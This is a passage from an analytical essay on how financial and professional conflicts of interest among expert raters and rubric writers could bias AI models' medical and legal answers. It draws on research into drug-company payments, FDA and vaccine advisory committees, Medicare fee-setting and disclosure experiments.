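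This is evidence against a large effect, but the test was crude. Norris's team counted a drug as recommended if the guideline described it as suitable for any group of patients, even with heavy restrictions. A panel could have moved a drug from last resort to first choice without changing the result. The equivalent change to the rubric for the warfarin question would be adding the line that names drug X as the first choice.

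Opinion pieces have the highest relative risk in the Cochrane review and by far the widest confidence interval. Lexchin describes an older dispute over the safety of calcium-channel blockers, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs. Among authors who defended the drugs, 96% had financial relationships with the manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. They were all writing about the same drugs, so differences between drugs cannot explain the gap, but companies may have hired experts who already thought the drugs were safe. An expert who writes a rubric alone may be more like someone writing an opinion piece than a member of a guideline panel, who has to persuade colleagues and usually works from a shared review of the evidence.

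Professional interests have received much less attention. The Cochrane reviewers found only one study, of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the estimate is uncertain (relative risk 2.10, confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). Any difference may reflect radiologists' income, their experience of finding tumours early, or the decision of panel organisers who already favoured screening to include them. There is no comparable evidence on lawyers who write "consult a lawyer" into a rubric.

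### The defence of industry ties

Research accounts for nearly two thirds of the money in the 2025 Open Payments data. Companies need doctors to run their trials, and those doctors learn things about a drug that others can't. Many see the payments as a mark of their impact and expertise, according to MedicalBrief. The American Medical Association maintains that payments do not necessarily imply undue influence (Healthcare Brew, *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*, 2026). CMS takes no position on which relationships are beneficial and which are conflicts.

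The prescribing studies are weakest on research ties. The studies of multiple sclerosis, cardiologists' fees and altruism all excluded research payments. In *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators* (2026), Su, Hammadeh and colleagues note that these payments have received relatively little study, even though they are the largest category. The evidence on speaking fees and meals therefore can't show how much a research grant would affect the ratings given by the cardiologist who ran the trial of drug X.

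Payments can also improve care when doctors prescribe too little of a good drug. In the economic model in *No Free Lunch?*, high prices lead doctors to prescribe too little of the cardiovascular drugs, and company payments move prescribing closer to the best level. Ellenbogen's paper cites a similar result for leadless pacemakers, small devices that sit inside the heart. Payments greatly increased their use in patients who clearly qualified and slightly increased it where the case was unclear. But Carey's team found no improvement in mortality to match the extra spending on cancer drugs. The effect on patients seems to depend a good deal on the drug.

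The strongest practical argument against a lab barring experts with any company ties is that it would exclude too many people. A lab that turned away every cardiologist who received a payment in 2022 would have excluded more than four fifths of cardiologists, including many whose only payment was for lunch. A lab that kept them would have to accept some risk of bias, which it could estimate at least roughly from the medical studies.

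### From prescriptions to ratings

The table uses the brand-name example to show how effects of this size could change a model. It keeps the example's other assumptions, but a rater's tie to a company now raises their preference for the brand-name answer by the proportion found in each study.

| Source of the estimate | Increase | Brand-name choices by raters with ties | Chatbot's brand-name share after training |
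|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0% | 45% | 12% |
| Marketing payments for cancer drugs | 4% | 47% | 13% |
| Any payment, multiple sclerosis drugs | 13% | 51% | 18% |
| Ties among guideline authors | 26% | 57% | 26% |
| Speaking fees, multiple sclerosis drugs | 53% | 69% | 48% |

The conversion from prescribing to rating is rough. A prescription depends on the patient, the insurer and the hospital's rules, while a rater just picks an answer, so the same tie could influence a rating more. It could also influence it less, because a rater who secretly favours a company's drug gains nothing from the company. The larger estimates in the table come from simple comparisons and probably partly reflect companies choosing to pay doctors who already favoured their drugs. This matters less here than in a study of what payments cause, because a rater who already favoured the drug would also tilt the ratings.

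The share of raters with ties may matter as much as the strength of the effect. At the 13% estimate, the chatbot would recommend the brand-name drug 18% of the time if raters with ties made a fifth of the comparisons, and 30% of the time if they made half. Ties to rival companies could offset each other, and about two thirds of the neurologists in the multiple sclerosis study had taken money from at least two of them. But they probably would not when the alternative is an old generic such as warfarin, which gets little marketing.

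### How guidelines reach a model

A biased guideline could affect a model even if none of the raters had a financial tie. Doctors learn guidelines in training and use them at work, so they are likely to give high marks to answers that follow them. This usually helps, because a panel that has reviewed the evidence is likely to know more than a single rater. But if the panel's financial ties biased its advice toward drug X, thousands of doctors could pass on that bias in good faith. They would have nothing to disclose, and comparing their ratings would not reveal the problem, because they would all have learned from the same guideline.

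Guidelines can also enter a model's training through the rubric. A doctor writing criteria for the warfarin question may well look up a cardiology society's recommendation and turn it into a criterion such as "recommends a newer blood thinner over warfarin". No one has measured how often experts write criteria this way, but a guideline is a natural source, particularly when a lab asks for standards that other doctors will accept.

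A second doctor who reviewed the rubric would probably check it against the same guideline, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the criterion was right. A guideline from a panel with different interests would be a better check. In the diabetes guidelines that Norris's team studied, 94% of the American Diabetes Association's authors declared financial ties, but none did at NICE, which advises England's health service.

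## Expert panels that rule on their own field

When doctors advise on doctors' fees, or lawyers decide who else may give legal advice, most members of the panel stand to gain or lose together. A cardiologist's speaking fees, by contrast, give her a stake that many of her colleagues don't share. Economists call it capture when a body's decisions come to serve the interests of its members or their funders. Governments often run this risk because they need people who know the field. In 2006 the US government had 916 advisory committees with 67,346 members.

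### The committee that advises on doctors' fees

Medicare sets doctors' fees by formula. Each service has a number of "relative value units" for the doctor's work, the running costs and the malpractice insurance. Medicare adjusts these for local costs and multiplies the total by a dollar rate, which was about $35.83 per unit in 2014. Officials can't easily judge how much work an operation takes, so they ask a committee of the American Medical Association, the Relative Value Scale Update Committee. According to *Industry Input in Policymaking* (Chan and Dickstein, 2018), one or more specialty societies survey their own members about the time and effort a service requires, then propose a value to the committee. The proposal needs two thirds of the committee's votes, and Medicare accepts about 90% of the committee's recommendations.

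The doctors who answer the survey and present the proposal usually earn money from the service. The voters are also doctors (specialty societies held 25 seats at the time of the study), but their interests differ because Medicare's total spending on fees has to fit a budget. A higher price for one specialty's operation therefore leaves less for everyone else.

To find out whether voters favoured specialties like their own, Chan and Dickstein needed a measure of closeness. Asking whether a voter performs the service in question would have missed a lot. A hand surgeon may never operate on a spine, but hand surgeons share many other services with the orthopaedic surgeons who do, and so gain from many of the same price rises. The researchers therefore described each specialty by the share of its work that each of 11,252 services made up. Two specialties with identical shares would gain or lose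 the same percentage of revenue from any change in prices. They defined the closeness, or affiliation, of two specialties as:

affiliation = −√(sum over all services of (share in one specialty − share in the other)²)

The highest possible value is 0, and more distant specialties have lower values. In this invented example, the orthopaedic surgeons are proposing a price for spinal surgery:

| Specialty | Office visits | Spinal surgery | Hand surgery | Tissue analysis | Affiliation with orthopaedics |
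|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Hand surgery | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% | −0.57 |
| Pathology | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.23 |

When several specialties made a proposal together, Chan and Dickstein matched each committee member with the closest of them, then averaged across the members.

In 4,423 proposals from 1992 to 2013, a one-standard-deviation increase in affiliation raised the recommended price by about 10%, and moving from the 10th percentile to the 90th raised it by 17%.

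Well-connected specialties might simply perform harder work, so the researchers compared services that were discussed at the same meeting and performed by the same mix of specialties. They also adjusted for each service's previous value, the patients who received it and the words in its official description. Most of the remaining variation came from which eligible specialties happened to join a proposal. That may depend on who could afford to run a survey that season. Specialties didn't seem to time their proposals for meetings with more sympathetic panel members.

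The committee could also have set higher prices for familiar services because it understood them better, though Chan and Dickstein think this unlikely. They argue that an unbiased committee that knew it tended to undervalue unfamiliar work would correct for that, so ignorance should make its prices less accurate but not lower on average. This is reasonable for a careful committee, but real doctors may well underestimate the difficulty of work they have never done.

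The researchers also estimated that if every proposal had the same affiliation, about 1.9% of revenue, or $1.3 billion a year in Medicare spending, would move between specialties. Emergency doctors, who bill under codes that few others use, would gain 17%. Allocating seats in proportion to the number of doctors in each specialty would change much less. Internal medicine would go from an average of 1.5 seats to 4 but gain less than 1% in revenue, because surgeons on the committee already bill for many of the same office visits. A lab that counted the specialties on its rubric team could likewise misjudge how varied the team's financial interests are, since doctors in different specialties may be paid for much the same work.

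### Bias and better information

Chan and Dickstein then asked why Medicare would tolerate such a committee. Medicare needs some "hard" information that others can check, such as how many minutes an operation takes, but much of what it needs is "soft", such as how difficult one operation is compared with another. In their model, specialists speak more frankly about soft information to people with similar interests, but have less reason to collect hard evidence for them.

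The data fit the second prediction fairly well. When affiliation was one standard deviation higher, each proposing specialty surveyed about 33% fewer doctors and received about 41% fewer responses. The effect on responses was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the number of proposing specialties.

To assess the overall quality of the committee's information, they looked at private insurers, which often base their prices on Medicare's. When Medicare's price for a service changed by 10%, private prices moved by about 9% if the change came from a committee decision, but only 3% to 4% if it didn't. Insurers also followed changes from high-affiliation proposals slightly more closely than changes from low-affiliation ones, but paid somewhat less overall. They may have trusted the committee's ranking of services but thought its prices were too high. This evidence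 is indirect, since an insurer can follow a price without believing it is right, and the difference between high and low affiliation was small. Still, Chan told Medical Xpress (2018) that an unbiased but very imprecise price may be worse than a biased one.

A lab faces the same choice between a specialist with ties and a generalist without them. Chan and Dickstein's model measures the harm from a wrong price by the square of the error, which makes the trade-off easy to calculate:

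average squared error = bias² + (random error)² / number of raters

Suppose specialists with ties rate a drug half a point too high on average, with a typical random error of half a point. Suppose also that generalists have no bias but a typical random error of one point.

| Raters averaged | Specialists with ties | Generalists without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

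The lab should choose the specialist if it uses one rater, but the generalists if it uses ten, because their random errors largely average out. This calculation assumes that the generalists make independent mistakes. Chan's defence of biased experts is therefore strongest for rare diseases and for rubrics that one person writes.

### Votes on new drugs

Unlike a stake that a whole profession shares, ties to a single company are usually held by only some members of a panel, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without them. The US Food and Drug Administration asks advisory committees of outside experts whether it should approve certain drugs, and usually follows their advice. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

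She reported odds ratios, which compare the odds that members with ties voted for the company seeking approval (the sponsor) with the odds for members without ties. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if half of the members without ties voted for the sponsor.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Votes for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
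| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The result for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.48). Their loyalties may have cancelled out, or experts sought by many companies may not depend on any of them. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) found that members who had received honoraria from both sides were even less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties.

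The figure for advisory boards is striking, but it is probably based on few people, because advisory board seats were not among the six most common kinds of conflict. Companies are also likely to choose advisers who already think well of their products.

Earlier studies had found weaker links between conflicts and votes, or none. Peter Lurie's team at Public Citizen, a consumer group, studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and votes. Pink Sheet reported that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed any outcomes. A study that the agency commissioned in 2009 found no significant link. Pham-Kanter had far more votes to analyse, so she could detect a smaller effect, but the evidence remains mixed. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration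 Advisory Committees* and found no consistent link for voting members. They did find one for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had 3 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

The agency's screening may explain part of the difference, because members with a conflict need a waiver to vote, while speakers aren't screened in the same way. On the committee for gastrointestinal drugs, members with conflicts cast 15.5% of the votes, all under waivers, according to *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*. If the agency refuses waivers to the people with the largest stakes, the voting studies will understate how much conflicts would affect the votes of an unscreened panel. Recruiters' published rules suggest that most pools of expert raters are not screened for conflicts.

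Applied to the brand-name example, Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 1.49 would raise the share of brand-name choices among raters with ties from 45% to 55%, and the chatbot's brand-name share after training from 12% to 23%. The ratio for advisory boards would raise the raters' share to 80%, the figure used in the example. So the example may be realistic for a company's closest advisers but exaggerated for most other people with ties.

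### Payments after the vote

A panel member with no ties at the time of the vote can acquire them later. For Science (2018), Charles Piller looked up 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. From 2013 to 2016, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the drugs' makers or competing firms. Seven received more than $1 million.

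In 2010 a panel backed Brilinta, a drug that prevents blood clots, by seven votes to one. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist who voted in favour, later received more than $200,000 for travel, fees and consulting from AstraZeneca, which makes Brilinta, and from companies with similar drugs. Halperin said the prospect of money had no influence on his vote. He also argued that a panel was better off with experienced people than with "a bunch of unconflicted high school students", although he agreed that the hope of future rewards can cause bias.

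Piller's figures don't show that the payments were rewards. Companies and the agency both want to work with leading specialists, so the same people would probably have received money even if they had never sat on a panel. Much of the money was research funding, some of which went to the doctors' universities. A better test would compare payments to members who voted for a drug with payments to members who voted against it.

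The FDA asks panel members to disclose a prospective employer but not payments they merely expect. *FDA Advisory Committees*, a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, called for more openness about how the agency decides what counts as a conflict. Expected payments are somewhat less of a problem for expert raters, because panel members vote in public while drug companies normally never see a doctor's ratings. The secrecy rules that prevent outsiders from studying raters' conflicts also protect the ratings from this influence. That protection would disappear if a lab disclosed who wrote each rubric.

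### The vaccine committee

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He gave conflicts of interest as his main reason, according to Partnership to Fight Infectious Disease (2025), a group that disputes the charge. Kennedy had said 97% of the committee's members had conflicts, citing a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine.

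Two months later, Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, and two colleagues published *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025). They found that the share of members reporting a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024, which is less than one person at a typical meeting. Most of the reported conflicts involved research support. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members had reported ties that bring in personal income, such as consulting fees or shares.

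The numbers could be too low, because they depend on what members chose to declare, or too high, because the records include past relationships and some that the CDC would not have treated as conflicts. Think Global Health found that only one of the 17 people Kennedy removed had reported any conflicts. She had run vaccine trials and had recused herself when the committee discussed vaccines related to her research. A member with a conflict could not vote on the product involved, on anything else from the same manufacturer or on directly competing vaccines, according to CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*.

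The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees, whom he called "distinctly unqualified". He found that Kennedy had ignored a law that requires advisory committees to be balanced, and he set aside the new committee's votes. The government appealed only the block on the appointees. According to Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026), the government's lawyer argued at a hearing on 6 October that the order was stopping the committee from working, and some of the appeal judges doubted that Murphy had justified it. The committee had not met since March. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) reports that a new charter narrowed the committee's role in June and that the health department is taking nominations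 for new members until 31 December. The magazine's publisher, a society of infectious disease doctors, is one of the groups that sued.

Whatever his motives, Kennedy used the charge of conflict to justify replacing a whole panel when its members reported few conflicts. A lab could misuse the same charge on a smaller scale. Most cardiologists have company ties, so a project manager who disliked what some of them said about a profitable partner's drug could cite those ties to drop the critical ones and keep those who gave more convenient answers. This would be harder if the lab decided which ties were disqualifying before anyone saw the ratings and held the replacements to the same rule.

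### Who may give legal advice

Lawyers have unusual control over their own market. Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. State supreme courts, whose judges are nearly all lawyers, usually make the final decision on what the restriction covers, and bar associations often help draft and enforce it.

The bar argues that only lawyers should practise law because clients can't judge legal work until it is too late. A badly drafted will may look fine until the person who signed it is dead. Lawyers also owe their clients confidentiality and loyalty, and can lose their licences. The American Bar Association, in its model Rule 5.5, justifies the restriction as protecting the public from unqualified people.

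There is less evidence of harm than this argument suggests. In *Policing the Professional Monopoly* (1981), Deborah Rhode surveyed the authorities that enforced the rules in US states. Only about 2% of the cases they reported both came from a customer's complaint and involved a specific injury to a customer. Some injured customers surely never realised what had gone wrong, or didn't think to tell the bar. But the figure suggests that most of the pressure to enforce the rules didn't come from harmed customers.

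England allows people who aren't lawyers to give most kinds of legal advice. *Contesting Professionalism* (2003), by Moorhead, Paterson and Sherr, compared lawyers and non-lawyers doing the same kinds of publicly funded work, such as welfare benefits and housing cases. The non-lawyers generally did the work to a higher standard, but they spent longer on each case, so they were not clearly better value. Specialisation seemed to matter more than a legal qualification. The non-lawyers worked for established agencies under contract to the government, so the study provides little evidence about untrained people who sell wills online.

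American courts have recognised that professionals have a stake in the rules they set for their own field. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service they sold for less than dentists did. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The ruling didn't depend on whether the dentists were sincere about safety.

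A rule of this kind can become part of a model's training just as a clinical guideline can, for example through criteria like PRBench's on unauthorised practice. Legal restrictions on unauthorised practice exist partly because earlier lawyers argued for them, but a lawyer who writes such a criterion is following current law and probably feels no conflict.

### Agreement within one profession

Labs often check raters against each other. If five lawyers agree on what a clause in a lease means, they are probably right. Their agreement is much weaker evidence when the question is whether an answer should end with "consult a lawyer", because they share the same training, fear of giving bad advice and financial interest in consultation fees. A similar doubt applies when radiologists on breast screening panels agree.

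Even Chan and Dickstein's method would miss this kind of bias. They could detect favouritism because some proposers were closer to the committee than others. If every specialty had been equally close, they would have found no effect, even if the committee overvalued everybody's work.

Even a weak shared bias can matter. If every lawyer in a pool were 7 percentage points too likely to prefer answers that recommend a lawyer, the pooled preference would shift as much as it did in the brand-name example. Removing the lawyers with the most to gain would barely help. Only people from outside the profession could reveal the bias (a later section discusses mixed panels). These outsiders also need to be checked for conflicts of interest, because a patients' representative may belong to a charity that drug companies fund. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer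 representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has paid less attention to this problem.

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether its raters favoured their own profession. A model may recommend seeing a professional because raters rewarded that advice, because the lab fears lawsuits or because the advice is right. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its products for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, which gives the company its own reason to train models to refer users to professionals.

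The clearest trend so far is a decline in medical disclaimers, such as warnings that the model is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put the same medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from about 26% to about 1%. A model can drop the disclaimer and still tell someone to see a doctor, but the two often appear together. Labs were hiring many more doctors over the same years. If those doctors did favour answers that send people to a professional, the labs' wish for more direct and useful answers seems to have outweighed that preference, at least for disclaimers. Nobody has published a similar count for legal or financial questions, where hiring a professional is more often optional and the person who does so usually pays for it.

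## Whether disclosure reduces bias

Disclosure is the usual first response to a conflict of interest. It costs little, and the people who disclose can keep their outside income. A recruiter could add a question about company payments to the forms that experts fill in before they start. In some experiments, however, advisers who had to disclose a conflict gave worse advice than advisers who could hide it. Studies of real disclosure laws are more encouraging, but those laws seem to have worked because doctors changed their behavior before any patient could look up the payments.

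### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. They assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon University students to be either advisers or estimators. The advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The estimators received a slip with an adviser's suggested value, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value.

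Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers paid out for one round, chosen at random. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full payment schedule, part of which is below.

| Estimator's guess | Estimator earns | Conflicted adviser earns |
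|---|---|---|
| Less than $0.50 too high | $5.00 | nothing |
| $0.51 to $1.00 too high | $4.50 | $1.00 |
| $2.51 to $3.00 too high | $2.50 | $4.00 |
| More than $5.00 too high | nothing | $5.50 |

One group of conflicted advisers gave their advice on slips that stated in large bold type that the adviser was paid according to how high the estimator guessed. The other group's slips did not disclose this. All advisers also privately wrote down their own best estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could tell exaggeration from honest error.

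| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

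Conflicted advisers suggested values $3.32 above their private estimates when they could hide the conflict and $7.10 above them when they had to disclose it. Estimators seem to have trusted the advice a little less when the conflict was disclosed, since their guesses were about $2.50 further from the suggestions. This was not enough to offset the increase of almost $4 in the suggestions.

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict. The first is moral licence. Most people feel some duty to the person they are advising, which restrains them, but exaggerating can seem fair once they have warned that person. The second is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. Both would produce higher suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

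One drawback of using coin jars was that exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, because most people underestimated the jars, which held $18.16 on average. Estimators who heard from advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest guessed $18.14 on average, which was almost exactly right, but they earned the least because their individual guesses varied so widely. The difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

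A second experiment, with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem because the advisers could judge house prices fairly well. Conflicted advisers exaggerated by $31,351 on average without disclosure and by $51,562 with it, even though they had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, which made their guesses more accurate. But they still didn't discount it enough, and earned $0.87 per house compared with $1.37 without disclosure.

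### Professionals and avoidable conflicts

Sunita Sah of Cornell University repeated the house-price experiment in 2019. Her advisers also exaggerated more when they had to disclose their conflicts of interest. Disclosure had little or no effect on listeners in her own data, but when she combined her data with the original results, listeners earned less with disclosure.

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports a series of studies in which real money created the conflicts. Disclosure tended to increase bias when ordinary participants played a financial adviser and to reduce it when they played a medical adviser. Among practising financial and medical advisers, disclosure usually reduced bias. Sah's explanation is that disclosure reminds people how they are supposed to behave. In this account, ordinary participants expect financial advisers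 to look after themselves, while the professionals have mostly learned to put clients first.

Advisers in the coin-jar experiment also couldn't refuse the conflict, whereas a doctor can turn down speaking fees. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether being able to refuse matters. Their advisers knew exactly how many dots on a large grid were filled in, and advised a partner who could see only a tiny part of it. The partner earned $5 for a guess within 10 dots of the right number, and the adviser earned $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. When advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure again made their advice more biased. It was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 without it.

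The researchers then let advisers choose between the conflicted payment and payment for an accurate guess. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted payment, compared with 33% of those who knew they would have to disclose it. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni, the figures were 39% without disclosure and 16% with mandatory disclosure. When disclosure was optional, 24% accepted the conflict, and everyone who refused it told their partner they had done so.

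| Advisers who could refuse the conflict | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: average exaggeration | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Third experiment: average exaggeration | 57 dots | 23 dots |
| Third experiment: those who accepted the conflict | 144 dots | 146 dots |

As the last row shows, disclosure helped because fewer alumni accepted the conflict. Those who accepted it still exaggerated just as much when they had to disclose it. If this also holds for expert raters, a disclosure form would help only by persuading some of them to give up a tie or avoid the questions that tie affects.

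Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments where advisers who exaggerate are plainly lying, which may explain some of the encouraging results. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told their advisers the true value to within a narrow range, and later feedback exposed anyone who had gone outside it. Church and Kuang let listeners punish advisers, and the punishment never failed against a guilty one. In some of Sah's studies, medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the listener, while financial advisers could honestly believe in what they recommended. The difference between the two groups, which she attributes to professional norms, could therefore arise because the medical advisers had no excuse for biased advice.

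Cain has earlier work to defend here, but the objection is serious for rating AI answers. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers also knew the exact number of dots. A cardiologist comparing two answers about blood thinners is more like an adviser estimating the value of coins in a jar. The right choice is uncertain, and she can favour drug X without thinking she is doing anything wrong.

### What happened when payments became public

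Disclosure laws show how doctors behave outside the laboratory, but researchers need to know what the doctors would have prescribed without the law. Comparing prescriptions before and after is not enough, because prescribing changes anyway as patents expire and new drugs arrive. Comparing states isn't enough either, because doctors in one state may always have prescribed more branded drugs. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons:

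effect = (after − before, where the law changed) − (after − before, where it did not)

In 2009 Massachusetts began to publish drug companies' payments to doctors in a searchable database. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, compared doctors there with doctors in four other states, using 5,730 doctors and 262 drugs in all. Their online appendix, *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure*, gives the average number of prescriptions each doctor wrote per month for each branded drug. These are the figures for drugs with a full four years of data:

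| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 1.01 | 0.94 | −0.07 |
| Other states | 0.85 | 0.91 | +0.06 |
| Difference | | | −0.13 |

If Massachusetts had followed the other states, its figure would have risen to 1.07, but the actual figure was about 12% lower. In Chao and Larkin's main model, which covers all the drugs and adjusts for each doctor's usual prescribing of each one, branded prescriptions fell by about 20%. When they left out generic drugs, their results implied a fall of about 14%.

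All these estimates assume that prescribing in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Nobody can prove this, and any other change in Massachusetts around 2009 could look like an effect of disclosure. The same law restricted some gifts and meals. Harvard, Tufts and Boston University also introduced their own limits on drug marketing within 14 months, though adjusting for such policies reduced the estimate only slightly.

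*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in counties on either side of the Massachusetts border, who are likely to have similar patients. Disclosure reduced prescriptions in all three classes of drug studied (statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics), but the effect varied widely among groups of doctors.

Accounts conflict on which doctors in Massachusetts changed their prescribing. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reported that doctors who prescribed the most were unaffected. However, its figures match an earlier draft of Chao and Larkin's paper, in which the doctors who didn't change were those who accepted the largest payments. In the published version, heavy prescribers of branded drugs account for most of the decline. In one set of results in the appendix, branded prescriptions fell by 19% among the top fifth of prescribers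 and by 4% among the bottom fifth.

Both findings could be true, because a heavy prescriber may take little company money. Selection may also explain the draft's result. If many doctors gave up payments when the law took effect, those who still accepted large sums were the ones least worried about how the payments looked. The alumni in Sah and Loewenstein's study showed the same pattern.

The national law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, set up Open Payments. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured its effect by comparing doctors in New York, Rhode Island and New Hampshire with doctors just across the border in Massachusetts and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws. The study counted new prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, by 1,249 doctors between 2011 and 2015. Branded prescriptions fell by 2%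 after the government proposed the rules and by 7% once companies had to start recording payments. The fall was 15% among the third of doctors with the highest drug spending before the law, and close to zero among the rest.

These percentages are approximate. Doctors in the three states newly covered by the law wrote an average of only 0.4 new branded statin prescriptions a month. In most months many wrote none, so the researchers added one to every count before calculating percentage changes. They report similar results from a method designed for counts. They also found no matching rise in generic prescriptions, so some patients may have gone without a statin that would have helped them.

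In both studies, the decline began before anyone could look up a doctor's payments, and Li and colleagues found little further change after the data went online. Patients therefore can't have caused the decline by switching doctors or asking for different drugs. Doctors may have accepted fewer meals and fees to avoid appearing biased, companies may have offered fewer, or the debate over the law may have made doctors more cautious. Neither study could establish which of these happened.

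Disclosure seems to have more effect when the public can easily find out what a doctor has received. Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined earlier laws in Maine and West Virginia, where that information was hard to find. She told Medical Economics that those laws had a "negligible to small effect" on switching from branded drugs to generics. According to HealthExec's *AIM*, the drugs were statins and a common class of antidepressants, so the choice of drugs probably does not explain the weaker result.

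The newest evidence is also weak. In 2021 the Sunshine Act expanded to cover nurse practitioners and other advanced practice providers. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (2026) estimates that this raised the generic share of their prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors. In the raw figures, doctors' generic share rose slightly more (2.6 points against 2.3), so the result depends on the researchers' adjustments.

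### How much people leave out

Under these laws, companies report the payments. A recruiter's form would rely on experts to declare their own conflicts, and medical authors' declarations are often incomplete. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) checked 45 Danish guidelines against a state register of doctors who work with drug companies. The register showed ties for 135 of the 254 guideline authors, but the guidelines disclosed ties for only three, all in one document. However, where medical societies had written instructions for guideline authors, the instructions didn't mention conflicts of interest, so many authors had probably never been asked about them. Most recruiters may not have asked their expert raters either.

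Asking experts to declare conflicts of interest doesn't reliably reveal them. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) examined 149 people who wrote American eye-care guidelines and declared no financial interests. Companies had paid 81 of them (54%). *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers 247 American doctors who had published studies of a surgical implant. Of the 182 who declared no conflict, 101 (55%) had received more than $100 from companies in the relevant three years.

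Most of these authors were probably not trying to deceive anyone. Journals often ask only about ties that are relevant to the paper, and doctors disagree about what is relevant. Many of the sums were also small. More than a third of the mesh authors with payments received between $100 and $1,000 and declared nothing. A doctor could easily forget a few lunches, or not think of them as a financial interest.

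Compliance with disclosure rules can be high. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* examined the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline and found that only one author had failed to declare a tie from the previous year. But extending the period from one year to three raised the share of authors with ties from about a third to more than half.

Payment registers have gaps, especially outside the United States, where drug industry associations run most of them and many let doctors opt out of being named. According to Lexchin, only an estimated 55% of company payments in the United Kingdom are listed under the recipient's name. A lab with British raters would therefore depend more on what the raters chose to disclose.

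### What disclosure could do for ratings

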